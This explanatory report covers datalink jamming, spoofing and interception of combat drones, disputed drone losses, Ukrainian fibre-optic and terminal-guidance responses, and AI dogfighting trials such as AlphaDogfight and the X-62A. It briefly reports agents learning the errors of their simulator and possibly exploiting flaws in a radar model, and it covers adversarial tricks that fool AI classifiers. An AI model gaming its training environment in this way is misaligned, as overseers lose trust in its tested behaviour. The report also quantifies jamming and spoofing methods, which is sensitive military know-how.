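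Relays can also connect aircraft whose links are incompatible. The F-22 and F-35 can't exchange data directly over their own stealthy links. Janes reports that in Project Hydra, a 2021 flight test, a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft carried a gateway that connected an F-22 to five F-35s. An uncrewed wingman would have the same problem if it didn't carry the same link as the fighter commanding it.

Short bursts give an enemy less time to notice a signal and aim a jammer at it, and they make the transmitter harder to find. Ghashghai calculates that shortening a message from 10 seconds to 10 milliseconds lets it be about 15 dB stronger at the enemy's listening receiver before it is detected. An order can fit into such a burst, but continuous video can't. Bursts do little against a jammer that is already transmitting across the whole band.

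Laser links are immune to radio jamming, and their narrow beams make them difficult to intercept. But clouds and rain absorb the light, and vibration makes it hard to keep the beam on a moving aircraft. Ghashghai considers lasers the most robust choice above about 12 km, where there is little cloud. A fighter that descends below that altitude still needs a radio as a backup.

Combining defences can give much more protection than the 40 dB in the worked example. Ghashghai studied a link against mobile ground jammers, the strongest of which radiated about 25,000 times as much power as the link. About 50 dB of protection seemed adequate for links shorter than 20 km. For longer links, combining spread spectrum, a high-gain antenna and null steering provided about 90 dB, enough even against the strongest jammer.

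Ghashghai concludes that the communications problems "appear solvable, but at a cost". That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but the study is from 2004 and assumes that the United States controls the air, so that all the jammers are on the ground. In a battle between two capable air forces, a jammer may be on an enemy aircraft, where it has a longer line of sight and can move closer. *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023) quotes Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, who assumes that communications will fail in places. Both views can be right, because a link may hold in most of the sky and still fail near a powerful jammer.

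### What else can go wrong with a link

People often call any electronic attack on a drone "jamming", but a defence against one kind of attack may be useless against another. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026) from the Association of Old Crows, a professional body for electronic warfare, classifies both jamming and GPS spoofing as "electronic attack".

| Threat | What the enemy does | Possible result | Main protection |
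|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming of the datalink | Drowns out the wanted signal | Orders or reports do not arrive | Spread spectrum, better antennas, shorter links |
| Spoofing | Sends a false signal that looks genuine | The aircraft follows a false order or position | Authentication, comparison with other sensors |
| Interception | Listens to the link | The enemy reads the data or locates the transmitter | Encryption for the data, fewer transmissions for the location |
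| Cyber attack | Changes or disables software | The aircraft or control station malfunctions, even with a perfect signal | Secure software, restricted access |
| Jamming of satellite navigation | Drowns out the navigation satellites | The aircraft loses an accurate position, though its datalink may still work | Inertial navigation, null-steering antennas |

Jamming is usually easy to notice because messages stop. Spoofing can be more dangerous because an aircraft that accepts a false position may fly to the wrong place without detecting the error. An attacker would need the secret keys to send false orders over a military link, but civilian satellite navigation signals are easier to imitate because their format is public.

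Satellite navigation is also easy to jam, as the same formula shows. GPS satellites orbit at about 20,200 km. If a jammer 100 km from the aircraft radiates as much power as a satellite, its signal arrives about 41,000 times as strong as the satellite's (46 dB). The Academy's communications reading notes that GPS signals reach the antenna weaker than the receiver's own background noise, and that the receiver can recover them only by using their known code.

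Navigation jamming can also affect communications. Aircraft that hop frequencies together need synchronized clocks, and Military Embedded Systems' *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* (2026) lists network timing among the functions that GPS interference degrades. Good onboard clocks can maintain timing during a temporary loss of GPS.

These differences limit what autonomy can solve. An aircraft that needs no orders after take-off is safe from jamming of its command link, but it still needs to know where it is, and an attacker may still try to deceive its sensors or alter its software. A pilot on board also has to deal with navigation jamming, but can look outside and notice when the indicated position doesn't match the coastline.

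### Why a stealthy aircraft may stay silent

A link can be unusable even when nobody is jamming it, because transmitting may reveal the aircraft. Stealth weakens the echo an aircraft returns to enemy radar, but not the aircraft's own radio signals.

The listener also has an advantage over radar. A radar signal travels to the aircraft and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while a datalink signal travels to the listener only once and weakens with the square. Suppose an aircraft's radar echo is made 10,000 times weaker, which cuts the range at which a certain radar detects it from 400 km to 40 km. If the enemy can pick up its datalink from 100 km, the aircraft loses much of that benefit whenever it transmits.

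Ghashghai calculates that a listener with one second to collect the signal could detect a link carrying about a million bits per second from more than 100 km away. This holds even if the antenna sends only a tenth as much power towards the listener as an antenna that radiates equally in all directions. Narrow beams make the link harder to detect, but for two aircraft flying at an altitude of 6 km and up to 250 km apart, the beam would have to be less than 3 degrees wide to avoid hitting the ground.

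Some defences against jamming make the transmitter easier for an enemy to detect. Quadrupling the transmitter's power doubles the link's range under jamming, but also doubles the range at which an enemy can detect the transmitter. Null steering blocks jamming at the receiver but does not hide the transmitter. Spread spectrum, short bursts and low side lobes help against both jamming and detection.

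Air forces respond with emission control, limiting their own radio and radar transmissions so that the enemy can't detect or locate them. The Academy's reading on electromagnetic protection recommends using passive sensors first, transmitting as late as possible and using no more power than necessary. These measures need no new hardware, but they leave everyone with less information.

The U.S. Army's *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* says that Russia and China each have several mobile systems that can locate, intercept and jam radio signals. Shephard Media's *Future of contested battlespace points to directional communications* warns that stealth fighters could expose themselves by connecting to older datalinks. The physics supports this warning, although the account draws on Northrop Grumman, which promotes its expertise in stealthy links.

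Layton, in *AI-Enabled War-in-the-Air*, imagines a harsher version, in which a defender scatters hundreds of cheap passive sensors over a wide area and uses AI to combine what they detect. Attacking aircraft would then have to avoid using radars and datalinks. This is a proposed concept, not a fielded system. Layton adds that noise, heat and appearance could still reveal an aircraft that transmitted nothing.

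An uncrewed wingman under emission control can receive orders without transmitting, so it may stay hidden while the pilot risks detection by sending them. But the pilot gets no acknowledgement and can't be sure an order arrived. If the pilot goes silent instead, the wingman's software may be unable to determine whether a jammer has blocked the link, an enemy has shot down the pilot's fighter, or the pilot has chosen not to transmit.

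## What happened when combat drones lost their links?

When a drone goes missing, people outside the operation can rarely tell whether an enemy jammed its link, its radio failed or its software went wrong. The owner would rather blame a fault than reveal that jamming worked, while the enemy would rather take credit. The public record on large drones is mostly a few disputed incidents. The war in Ukraine provides much more evidence, but mostly about small drones.

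### Predator video in Iraq, 2009

Militants used a $26 program to intercept video from Predator drones, but nobody has shown that they jammed the aircraft or took control of it. HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says* cites a senior US defence official who saw no evidence of either. US forces found recorded video on a captured militant's laptop in Iraq in December 2008 and on more laptops the following July.

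The US military had known about the weakness for more than a decade but assumed that its opponents could not exploit it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the Predator's manufacturer used its own communications technology, which did not work easily with common encryption systems. Adding encryption would also have delayed the aircraft and raised its price. By 2009, the military had at least 600 drones and thousands of ground stations to upgrade.

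The leaked video could show militants which buildings and roads the Americans were watching. But the links kept working, and the incident is not evidence of how well they would have resisted jamming.

### The RQ-170 in Iran, 2011

On 29 November 2011, US operators lost contact with an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy reconnaissance drone on a CIA mission. Iran soon displayed what appeared to be the same aircraft, largely intact, but almost all other details of the incident are disputed.

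Iran's military first said that it had shot the drone down. An unnamed Iranian engineer later gave a different account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications link, which forced it onto autopilot, and then sent it false GPS signals. By his account, the drone landed in Iran at a location that its navigation system registered as its base in Afghanistan. He said that the two sites were at almost the same altitude, but an error of a few metres damaged the drone's underside.

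US officials blamed a malfunction. They initially said the drone had been flying over western Afghanistan and had glided across the border, but a source told International Business Times that it had been on a surveillance mission over Iran. A ten-week CIA review followed. A former intelligence official told Fox News that one of the drone's three main data streams had begun sending its operator bad information, which may have led the operator to land it by mistake. A congressional official familiar with the review firmly ruled out Iranian jamming. But the investigators could not reproduce the fault and no longer had the aircraft to examine.

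US officials had another reason to suspect a malfunction. The drone was programmed to return to base if it lost its link (Dawn, 2011). This counts against jamming alone, but not against the engineer's story, in which the drone was returning to base but had the wrong location for it. His explanation of the damage adds little support, because he was working on the captured aircraft and already knew about the damage.

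A former US Navy electronic warfare specialist told The Christian Science Monitor that such deception was "certainly possible". Other US experts doubted that Iran could do it, though the Monitor reported that none of the technical hurdles was impossible to overcome. The hijacking is therefore plausible but unproven. If it did happen, the decisive step was deceiving the navigation system, and a drone with more autonomy but the same reliance on GPS could have landed in the same place.

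### The S-70 over Ukraine, 2024

The Sukhoi S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter") is closer to a combat jet than either of the American drones. It is a stealthy flying wing that weighs more than 20 tonnes, and Russia designed it to work with the crewed Su-57 fighter. On 5 October 2024, one fell near Kostiantynivka, about 16 km inside Ukrainian-held territory.

Video from the ground shows one jet firing at another at close range. According to The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024), the wreckage is undeniable proof that the downed aircraft was an S-70. The attacker was almost certainly Russian and probably an Su-57, but Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, notes that the video doesn't positively identify the type. The wreckage also contained parts of a glide bomb. Jennings takes this as a sign of a combat mission, although Russia may have been testing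 the drone in combat.

Neither government had officially explained the shootdown when BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* appeared. The claim that Russia lost control comes from several places:

- Russian news channels quoted unnamed defence ministry officials, who said that the drone malfunctioned on a test flight and that the fighter accompanying it shot it down for safety.
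- Kyiv Post cites radio intercepts in which the drone malfunctioned and the Su-57's pilot tried and failed to regain control by radio. Controllers then ordered him to fire.
- Britain's Ministry of Defence judged it likely that Russia had lost control and fired only after exhausting its attempts to recover the drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*.
- Analysts whom the BBC consulted also thought a loss of control most likely, "possibly" because of Ukrainian jamming.

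It is less certain that the two aircraft were flying as a team. A former senior US Air Force official told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine*) that Russia had more likely sent the fighter to chase a drone that was already out of control.

A fault seems somewhat more likely than jamming. Both accounts that name a definite cause describe a malfunction, though the Russian officials had a motive to do so and the intercepts remain unconfirmed. Ukraine made no official claim that its jammers had defeated Russia's most advanced drone, though it would have had good reason to publicise such a success. An aircraft that has only lost its link would normally turn back or circle, but this one kept flying west across the front. That suggests its flight control or navigation failed, unless Russia had given it no working routine for a lost link. Still, the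 area was full of jammers, and the public evidence can't rule out jamming.

Shooting down a stray drone isn't unusual. The War Zone points out that the United States did so several times during its campaigns after 2001. But this drone's failure put a pilot at risk, because shooting it down brought a crewed Su-57, one of only about 30 that Russia had, within reach of Ukrainian air defences.

### What jamming does to small drones in Ukraine

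Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones. The operator wears goggles that show the drone's camera feed and usually flies the drone into the target, where it explodes. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, reports that Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025.

Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, finds that only a "small fraction" of Ukraine's drones reach their targets and that fewer still do decisive damage, according to a summary of his paper by Allison, the editor of the UK Defence Journal. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a RUSI estimate that about one in ten larger strike drones reaches its target. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed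 to have neutralised more than 260,000 Russian drones between January and mid-August 2026, a figure that UK Defence Journal (2026) describes as unverified.

These figures show that a drone force can be useful even when most of its aircraft never arrive, as long as each one is cheap. They combine losses from jamming with losses from guns, missiles and other causes, so they aren't evidence that jammers stop nine drones in ten.

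According to Molloy, FPV drones mainly used two bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 MHz, but by 2025 they were spread between about 300 and 1,200 MHz. A jammer that once covered 868 to 915 MHz now has to cover 19 times as much spectrum, which makes it about 13 dB weaker at any one frequency. Neither army has enough jammers to cover the whole range along the front, so gaps remain.

Operators have also moved from analogue to digital video. Anyone with a portable receiver on the right frequency could watch an analogue feed and see where the drone was heading, much as the militants in Iraq had done. Some drones now carry Ukrainian SIM cards so their operators can control them over the mobile phone network.

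### Fibre-optic control

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies. The cable carries the commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam. Unlike software guidance, the cable also leaves the operator in full control until impact.

In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, reported that a Ukrainian official had said Russian FPV drones, particularly fibre-optic ones, threatened every road into Kostiantynivka, Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad and were hindering aid deliveries. By early 2026, Russian crews were also landing fibre-optic drones beside supply routes and leaving them there until a vehicle approached, according to a later report from the institute. The cable works without line of sight, whereas a radio-controlled drone on the ground could easily lose its signal behind a hill.

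The cable's length limits the drone's range. Forces News (January 2026) reported that the Ukrainian manufacturer Ptashka had shown a drone it claimed carried a 50 km spool. The cable can also snag or break. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50 km spool used to cost about $300 and now costs about $2,500, while an entire radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Both armies import most of their cable from China.

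As a rough calculation, suppose a radio drone costs $350, a fibre-optic drone costs the same plus its spool, and the two otherwise differ only in their exposure to jamming. At the old spool price, fibre was cheaper per drone that arrived if jamming stopped more than 46 per cent of the radio drones. At the new price, jamming would have to stop more than 88 per cent. Fibre is therefore no longer a cheap answer to moderate jamming, although shorter spools cost less and an army may pay extra to hit an important target.

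### Guidance for the last part of the flight

The other response is terminal guidance. The operator chooses a target on the screen, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it without further commands.

The last part of the flight is where a radio link is most likely to fail. The drone is descending, so a hill or a building may come between it and its operator. It is also approaching any jammer that the target carries. Suppose the operator is 10 km from the drone and the target vehicle has a jammer as powerful as the operator's transmitter. With the same 10 dB margin as in the earlier jamming example, the command link fails at these distances:

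| Protection of the link | Distance from the vehicle when the link fails | Time left at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 3.2 km | 105 seconds |
| 30 dB | 1 km | 33 seconds |
| 40 dB | 316 m | 11 seconds |

Terminal guidance therefore works best alongside a fairly good radio. A small camera and processor can follow a vehicle for 11 seconds fairly easily. At 3.2 km, however, the vehicle may be too small in the picture to recognise, and in 105 seconds it may drive behind a building.

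Molloy confirms that both armies have added terminal guidance to FPV drones in response to jamming. Independent figures for its success rate are much harder to find than manufacturers' claims. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counts 130 intermediate-range drone strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, continuing a rise that began in January. This shows that many drones were getting through, but not how much onboard guidance helped.

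Some missiles already search for targets without a human link. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Bronk describes the first version of Brimstone, a missile that Britain is believed to have given Ukraine. Operators assign the missile an area, which it searches for tanks and other vehicles. Jamming can still affect weapons that navigate partly by satellite, such as GMLRS rockets, and Militarnyi notes that electronic warfare plays a significant part in defeating them.

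### How much of this applies to combat jets?

The failure rate of small drones is a poor guide to the failure rate of jets. A $350 drone can only have a very cheap radio, while a combat jet can use secure waveforms and null-steering antennas, which make its link thousands or millions of times harder to jam.

Flying higher also exposes an aircraft to more jammers. A jammer at ground level can reach a drone flying at 50 m from only about 29 km away, against the 410 km calculated earlier for a jet at 10,000 m, so the jet is exposed to jammers across an area 200 times as large. Most of them will be too far away to produce a strong signal at the jet, and its height also gives it a clear path to its own commander. But a country defending itself against jets will use stronger jammers than those that protect a trench. Large aircraft aren't immune either. Bronk and two colleagues wrote in 2022 that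 Ukrainian forces had found Russia's A-50 radar and command aircraft "fairly easy to degrade via electronic attack", according to RUSI's *Ukrainian Sources*.

Larger drones have done well against weak defences. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used armed Turkish TB2 drones to help destroy Armenia's air defences. Barrie and colleagues report that Armenia lost 60 surface-to-air missile systems in the first two weeks, while Azerbaijan lost at least 22 drones over the whole war, plus four that Armenia captured. A capable air force would be a much harder opponent than Armenia, which struggled to track the drones by radar, barely coordinated its defences and had electronic warfare equipment that reportedly performed poorly.

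Fibre-optic cable, one of the two Ukrainian remedies, is useless for a fighter. A jet flying at 250 m/s would unwind a 50 km spool in 200 seconds, even if the cable didn't break when the jet turned. The other, terminal guidance, suits fighters much better, and air-to-air missiles have long homed in on targets by themselves.

Air forces can't copy Ukraine's tolerance for losses. If a wingman fleet lost 5 per cent of its aircraft on each sortie, whether to lost links or anything else, half the fleet would be gone after 14 sorties. Air forces may also struggle to match Ukraine's pace of change. Molloy says innovation there takes weeks, while the Pentagon's effort to encrypt its drone video shows how long a large fleet can take to upgrade. A jet that starts with a far better link may still fall behind if its enemy adapts faster.

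Combat between jets also leaves less time to react. An FPV drone flies about 300 m during a ten-second break in the link, towards a vehicle that its operator has already chosen. Two jets closing at 600 m/s come 6 km closer in that time, and one of them may fire, turn away or be joined by others. Terminal guidance in Ukraine mostly finishes an attack that a person has begun. Its use there is good evidence that software can finish such an attack when the link fails, but weak evidence that it can choose well among new aircraft that appear while the pilot is out of contact.

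## How well can AI fly an air battle?

Air combat is harder to automate than a drone's terminal guidance, which only has to keep the drone pointed at a vehicle that somebody has already chosen. In air combat, the target manoeuvres, shoots back and tries to mislead its attacker. Researchers began with the part that is easiest to simulate, a close-range dogfight between two aircraft.

In 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s against each other, and the best ones also fought a human pilot. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) describe Lockheed Martin's second-place entry. Nearly all of them worked on it at the company, so this is a developer's account, but it is candid about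 why the agent lost the final.

### How the agent learned to fight

The agent used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, explain that the aim is to find the best policy, meaning a rule that chooses an action in every situation. The best policy has the highest expected value of

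G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so a reward counts for less the later it comes.

Fifty times per simulated second, Lockheed Martin's agent received the state of both aircraft and set the throttle, rudder and other controls. It damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone in front of the agent's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

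(3,000 − d) / 2,500

so a shot from 500 feet did five times as much damage as one from 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost when its "health" reached zero or when it flew below 1,000 feet. A fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

An untrained agent almost never gets its opponent into such a narrow cone, so it would earn nothing and learn nothing. The team therefore added smaller rewards for getting closer to a shot, with advice from fighter pilots. One of them depends on θ, the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, scaled so that 0 means pointing straight at the opponent and 1 means pointing straight away. Leaving out some smoothing, this reward is

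1 − θ if the agent is behind the opponent

−1 if the agent is in front of the opponent

An agent earns 1 point for being behind its opponent with its nose pointed at the target. It loses a point if it ends up in front, wherever it is pointing, because the opponent may be able to shoot it. A separate penalty of up to 4 points near the minimum altitude discourages the agent from diving too low to gain a better position.

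By changing the rewards, the team produced three policies with different fighting styles:

| Policy | What earns the most reward | How it fights |
|---|---|---|
| Control zone | Staying behind the opponent, where the opponent can do little about it | Works for position before it shoots |
| Aggressive shooter | Pointing at the opponent from any side, with more reward for close shots | Takes the most damaging shots but leaves itself open to a counter-attack |
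| Conservative shooter | Pointing at the opponent from any side, with equal reward at every range | Holds a firing position and evades shots from any distance |

A fourth neural network, the policy selector, chooses one of the three policies ten times a second. Against every opponent the team tried, the combination won at least as often as its best single policy, and in many cases much more often. A team can also add a new specialist policy later without retraining the old ones.

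Training each specialist took up to a month on a computer that ran 21 simulations at once, and training the selector took up to another week. The agent first fought easy scripted opponents. The team then added older versions of the agent and imitations of its rivals, and had it fight the opponents that were hardest for it to beat more often. The agent did not learn from recordings of human pilots.

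Pope and colleagues found that identical trained networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors, probably because the processors round numbers differently. Repeated 50 times a second, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places during training. Testers still have to check a trained network on the same hardware the aircraft will carry, even though the network may be deterministic in principle.

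### Second place, and five wins over a pilot

Before the final, the team tested its agent in 100 fights against each of three opponents, all of which were earlier versions of the agent or single policies the team had built. The agent won 191 of the 300 fights, lost 57 and drew 52.

Lockheed Martin's agent lost the final to one from Heron Systems, a small company that Shield AI later bought. Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7 per cent more shots but took them from further away, so they did less damage. Inside 800 feet it tended to break off to seek a better position for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking head-on. In most fights Lockheed Martin's agent did not survive the first pass, and Heron's finished with little health left.

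The team suspects that its training method caused this. It had given the practice aircraft ten times the normal health so that the agents would spend longer in firing positions. An agent that can absorb ten times the damage has good reason to plan for the next pass, but in the tournament there usually wasn't one. The agent also had no information about its opponent's health, so it sometimes let a nearly beaten opponent go. Agents adapt to the rules of their simulator, even when those rules are wrong, so the problem is not limited to this tournament.

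Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course five times out of five. If the two had been evenly matched, the agent would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of winning all five, so it was probably better than this pilot under these rules. But it faced only one pilot, and the rules suited it. It took many of its shots head-on or from the side, and Pope and colleagues acknowledge that nose-to-nose attacks are not feasible when survival comes first.

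The simulated gun also required no real marksmanship, because the simulator counted a hit whenever the nose pointed directly at the target. A real pilot has to aim well ahead of a crossing jet, because a cannon shell takes roughly half a second to travel 2,000 feet, and a jet crossing at 250 m/s moves about 120 m in that time.

### What the AI had that a pilot lacks

The simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and rate of rotation. A pilot has to judge these by eye while turning hard, and can easily lose sight of the opponent.

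*Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), by Browne, Harp and two other US Air Force officers, makes this its main criticism of the trials and says that the human "had no such advantages". That is slightly too strong, because the pilot wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed the distance and angle to the opponent, according to the supplement to the Lockheed Martin paper. An icon pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view, and the picture flashed red when the opponent scored. The pilot still had far less information than the agent, and had to turn it into a mental picture before using it.

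The trials tested two of the six tasks of an air engagement, manoeuvring and a simplified form of firing. Neither side had to find the other, decide whether it was hostile or choose whether to fight.

### From the simulator to a real F-16

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then moved the software into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that its computers can imitate other aircraft. AI agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 near Edwards Air Force Base in California, in what DARPA later called the first in-air dogfights between an AI and a human pilot. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour.

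Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. It also said the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight, a very fast pace for such software. When DARPA announced the flights in April 2024, it did not disclose who had won.

The closest thing to a public result is a comment by Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who flew in the X-62A in May 2024. Browne and colleagues report that he said the AI had "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot. They also point out that the Air Force wrongly stated in its press release that nobody on board touched the controls at any point in the flight. The AI flew only parts of it, and could not take off, fly to the test area, set up the dogfight, return to base or land. The Air Force corrected the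 release after Browne and colleagues complained.

According to Browne and colleagues, the AI also could not fight without a continuous feed of high-quality data from the opposing aircraft. An enemy will not supply that data. Although the X-62A's AI was on board and needed no distant pilot, it still depended on a radio link, and jamming that link would have left it without a target.

The flights were still an advance on the simulator, because the AI had to handle a real aircraft in real air, near an opponent it could collide with. It apparently did so safely. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* says that AI-enabled systems now "routinely" fly mock dogfights within visual range, and that combat beyond visual range is the next step.

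### Why longer range is harder

At long range, even the target's position is uncertain. If a sensor's direction measurement is wrong by half a degree, it misplaces an aircraft by about 9 m at 1 km and by about 870 m at 100 km. More seriously, the track may be wrong altogether. Browne and colleagues, who have thousands of flying hours between them, say that displays sometimes show friendly aircraft as enemies, enemies as friends, or aircraft where there are none. If each of four tracks could be an enemy, a friend or nothing, there are 81 possible situations. The AlphaDogfight agent had exact information about its situation, so it only had to deal with one possibility.

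The longer timescale also makes learning harder. Lockheed Martin's agent discounted future rewards by 1% per step (a discount factor of 0.99). At 50 steps a second, a reward loses half its value in about 1.4 seconds. That suits a gunfight, but a long-range missile may take a minute, or 3,000 steps, to arrive. By then the value of a hit shrinks to 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or less than a trillionth, so training would give the launch almost no credit for the hit.

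A discount factor closer to 1 would help, but it makes training less stable, because the agent has to work out which of thousands of actions earned the reward. Making big decisions less often would also help. If a policy chooses a tactic once a second and leaves the steering to other software, the reward for a hit one minute later keeps 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 per cent, of its value. Gorton and colleagues recommend such layered models and call for more research on beyond-visual-range combat and on teams of aircraft.

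Opponents can hide much more at long range, too. They may switch off their radars, release decoys, use jamming to create false tracks or pretend to retreat. Training only against opponents that hide nothing gives an agent no reason to learn that its sensor data may be misleading.

With more aircraft, wingmen must also avoid firing at the same target while leaving another unengaged. Gorton and colleagues describe a popular training method in which the agents share all their information during training but afterwards act only on their own observations. In principle this should work well under jamming, because each aircraft learns to cooperate without constant messages. But each one must still be able to predict roughly what the others are doing, which is harder when their sensors disagree.

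### Flights beyond visual range

Saab, the Swedish manufacturer of the Gripen fighter, and Helsing, a German defence AI company, began with longer-range combat. Helsing's Centaur software flew a Gripen E on three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the last against a real Gripen D. Centaur carried out beyond-visual-range manoeuvres and signalled when to fire, while a pilot on board kept the decision to shoot. Combat at this range is closer to what air forces need than a gun duel, but three flights are far too few to show how Centaur compares with a good pilot.

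DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme covers combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. DARPA plans to use F-16s with pilots on board first and uncrewed aircraft later. Part of the work is to build fast simulations that track the uncertainty in their own predictions. That is a sensible priority, because Lockheed Martin's agent learned the errors in its simulator.

Shield AI has moved in stages from simulated partners to real ones. In February 2025 its Hivemind software flew General Atomics' MQ-20 jet along set routes and around forbidden zones. In a second test, the MQ-20 flew in formation with a simulated copy of itself (a "digital twin"), according to Defence Blog's *AI takes control of Avenger drone in live tests*. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) says that the MQ-20 made its first simulated air-to-air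 kill in June 2025. Hivemind first flew a CCA, the YFQ-44A, in February 2026, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026).

On 26 October 2026 Hivemind flew several CCAs together. Shield AI, which announced the flight in November, said they flew in formation and used "collaborative beyond-visual-range counter-air tactics" (*Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*, Defense Daily). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes it as the first such flight by CCAs. Earlier in October, an F-22 pilot had directed a single YFQ-44A in the air, in a test that the Air Force itself announced.

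The formation flight suggests that the software can coordinate real jets, which is harder than flying beside a simulated one, but it is much weaker evidence of how well they would fight. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which relays a Defense News report, notes that Shield AI did not specify how many aircraft took part or which models. Judging the tactics would also require knowing whether the opponents were real, whether the CCAs found them with their own sensors, and how often the CCAs won.

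"Beyond visual range" can also mean that a drone is out of its operator's sight, which is useful but much less demanding, and unrelated to the range of the combat. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation systems command, quotes a Navy programme official describing an autonomous BQM-177A target drone on a mission "beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator".

### Perception, data and deception

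Browne and colleagues argue that autonomous combat aircraft face three problems that more money and effort will not necessarily solve: the software can't perceive a confusing battle reliably, nobody has enough data to train it, and an enemy can trick it. The four officers describe themselves as test pilots who have flown drones and stealth fighters. They don't dismiss AI's potential in military aviation and support further research.

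Their argument about perception is a convincing criticism of the tests. DARPA's dogfights gave the AI its opponent's position, so success in them is almost no evidence that an AI can work it out. Their argument is less convincing as a comparison with people, who also misread what they see. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots over Iraq flew close enough to see two US Black Hawk helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. An AI can be useful despite making such errors, but air forces need to know how often it makes them, and the published tests don't provide that figure.

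Browne and colleagues rely heavily on evidence from self-driving cars. Using information from 2024, they say that companies such as Waymo and Cruise, after more than $100 billion of spending across the industry, had "yet to successfully deploy fully autonomous vehicles". That claim was doubtful even then and is weaker now. Waymo has carried paying passengers in Phoenix without a driver since 2020, and by the end of 2025 it provided hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities. Cruise did fail, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

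Waymo's success undermines the claim that machine perception fails as soon as it is used in the real world, but it doesn't show that the same methods will work in air combat. Waymo maps its cities carefully and collects data from millions of ordinary journeys, and other drivers are not trying to make its cars crash. When a car can't work out what to do, it can also slow down, stop and get advice from a remote worker, whereas a fighter can't stop and jamming may cut it off from help.

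Real air combat also produces very little data. According to Browne and colleagues, the two most recent documented American shootdowns of crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017. Much of the other military data is secret, scattered or unlabelled, or describes outdated equipment. They also cite a cancer-detection program whose accuracy fell from 93 to 70 per cent when researchers moved it to another hospital, where details such as the lighting were different.

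The shortage matters less for manoeuvring than they suggest. Lockheed Martin's agent needed no recordings of combat, because the laws of flight are well known and a simulator can generate as many dogfights as a team's budget allows. Their statement that the most advanced algorithms "can only regurgitate training data in complex ways" is also a poor description of an agent that learned by trial and error. The objection is much stronger for sensors and enemy behaviour. A simulator's designers cannot include a secret enemy jammer they have never seen, and an agent may learn to exploit small errors in a radar model.

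Human pilots have to prepare for the same war with the same shortage of data. Their advantage, according to Browne and colleagues, is that they can recognise when they don't understand a situation, look for more information and improvise. This is probably the most important difference, and testers could measure it by showing an AI false or contradictory tracks and counting how often it holds its fire or asks for help.

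Most of the evidence on deceiving AI comes from outside air combat. Small stickers on a stop sign made an image classifier label it a speed-limit sign with over 90 per cent confidence. In another study, barely visible changes to radar images made software misclassify military vehicles up to 64 per cent of the time. US Marines got past a DARPA surveillance system by walking in a cardboard box, carrying branches or turning somersaults.

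The radar study is the closest to air combat, but changing an image is easier than producing the same effect with radio signals sent at a moving jet. The Marines' tricks are more worrying in that they required no knowledge of the software. A fighter's AI could combine radar, infrared and radio emissions, so a trick that fools only one sensor would be less effective.

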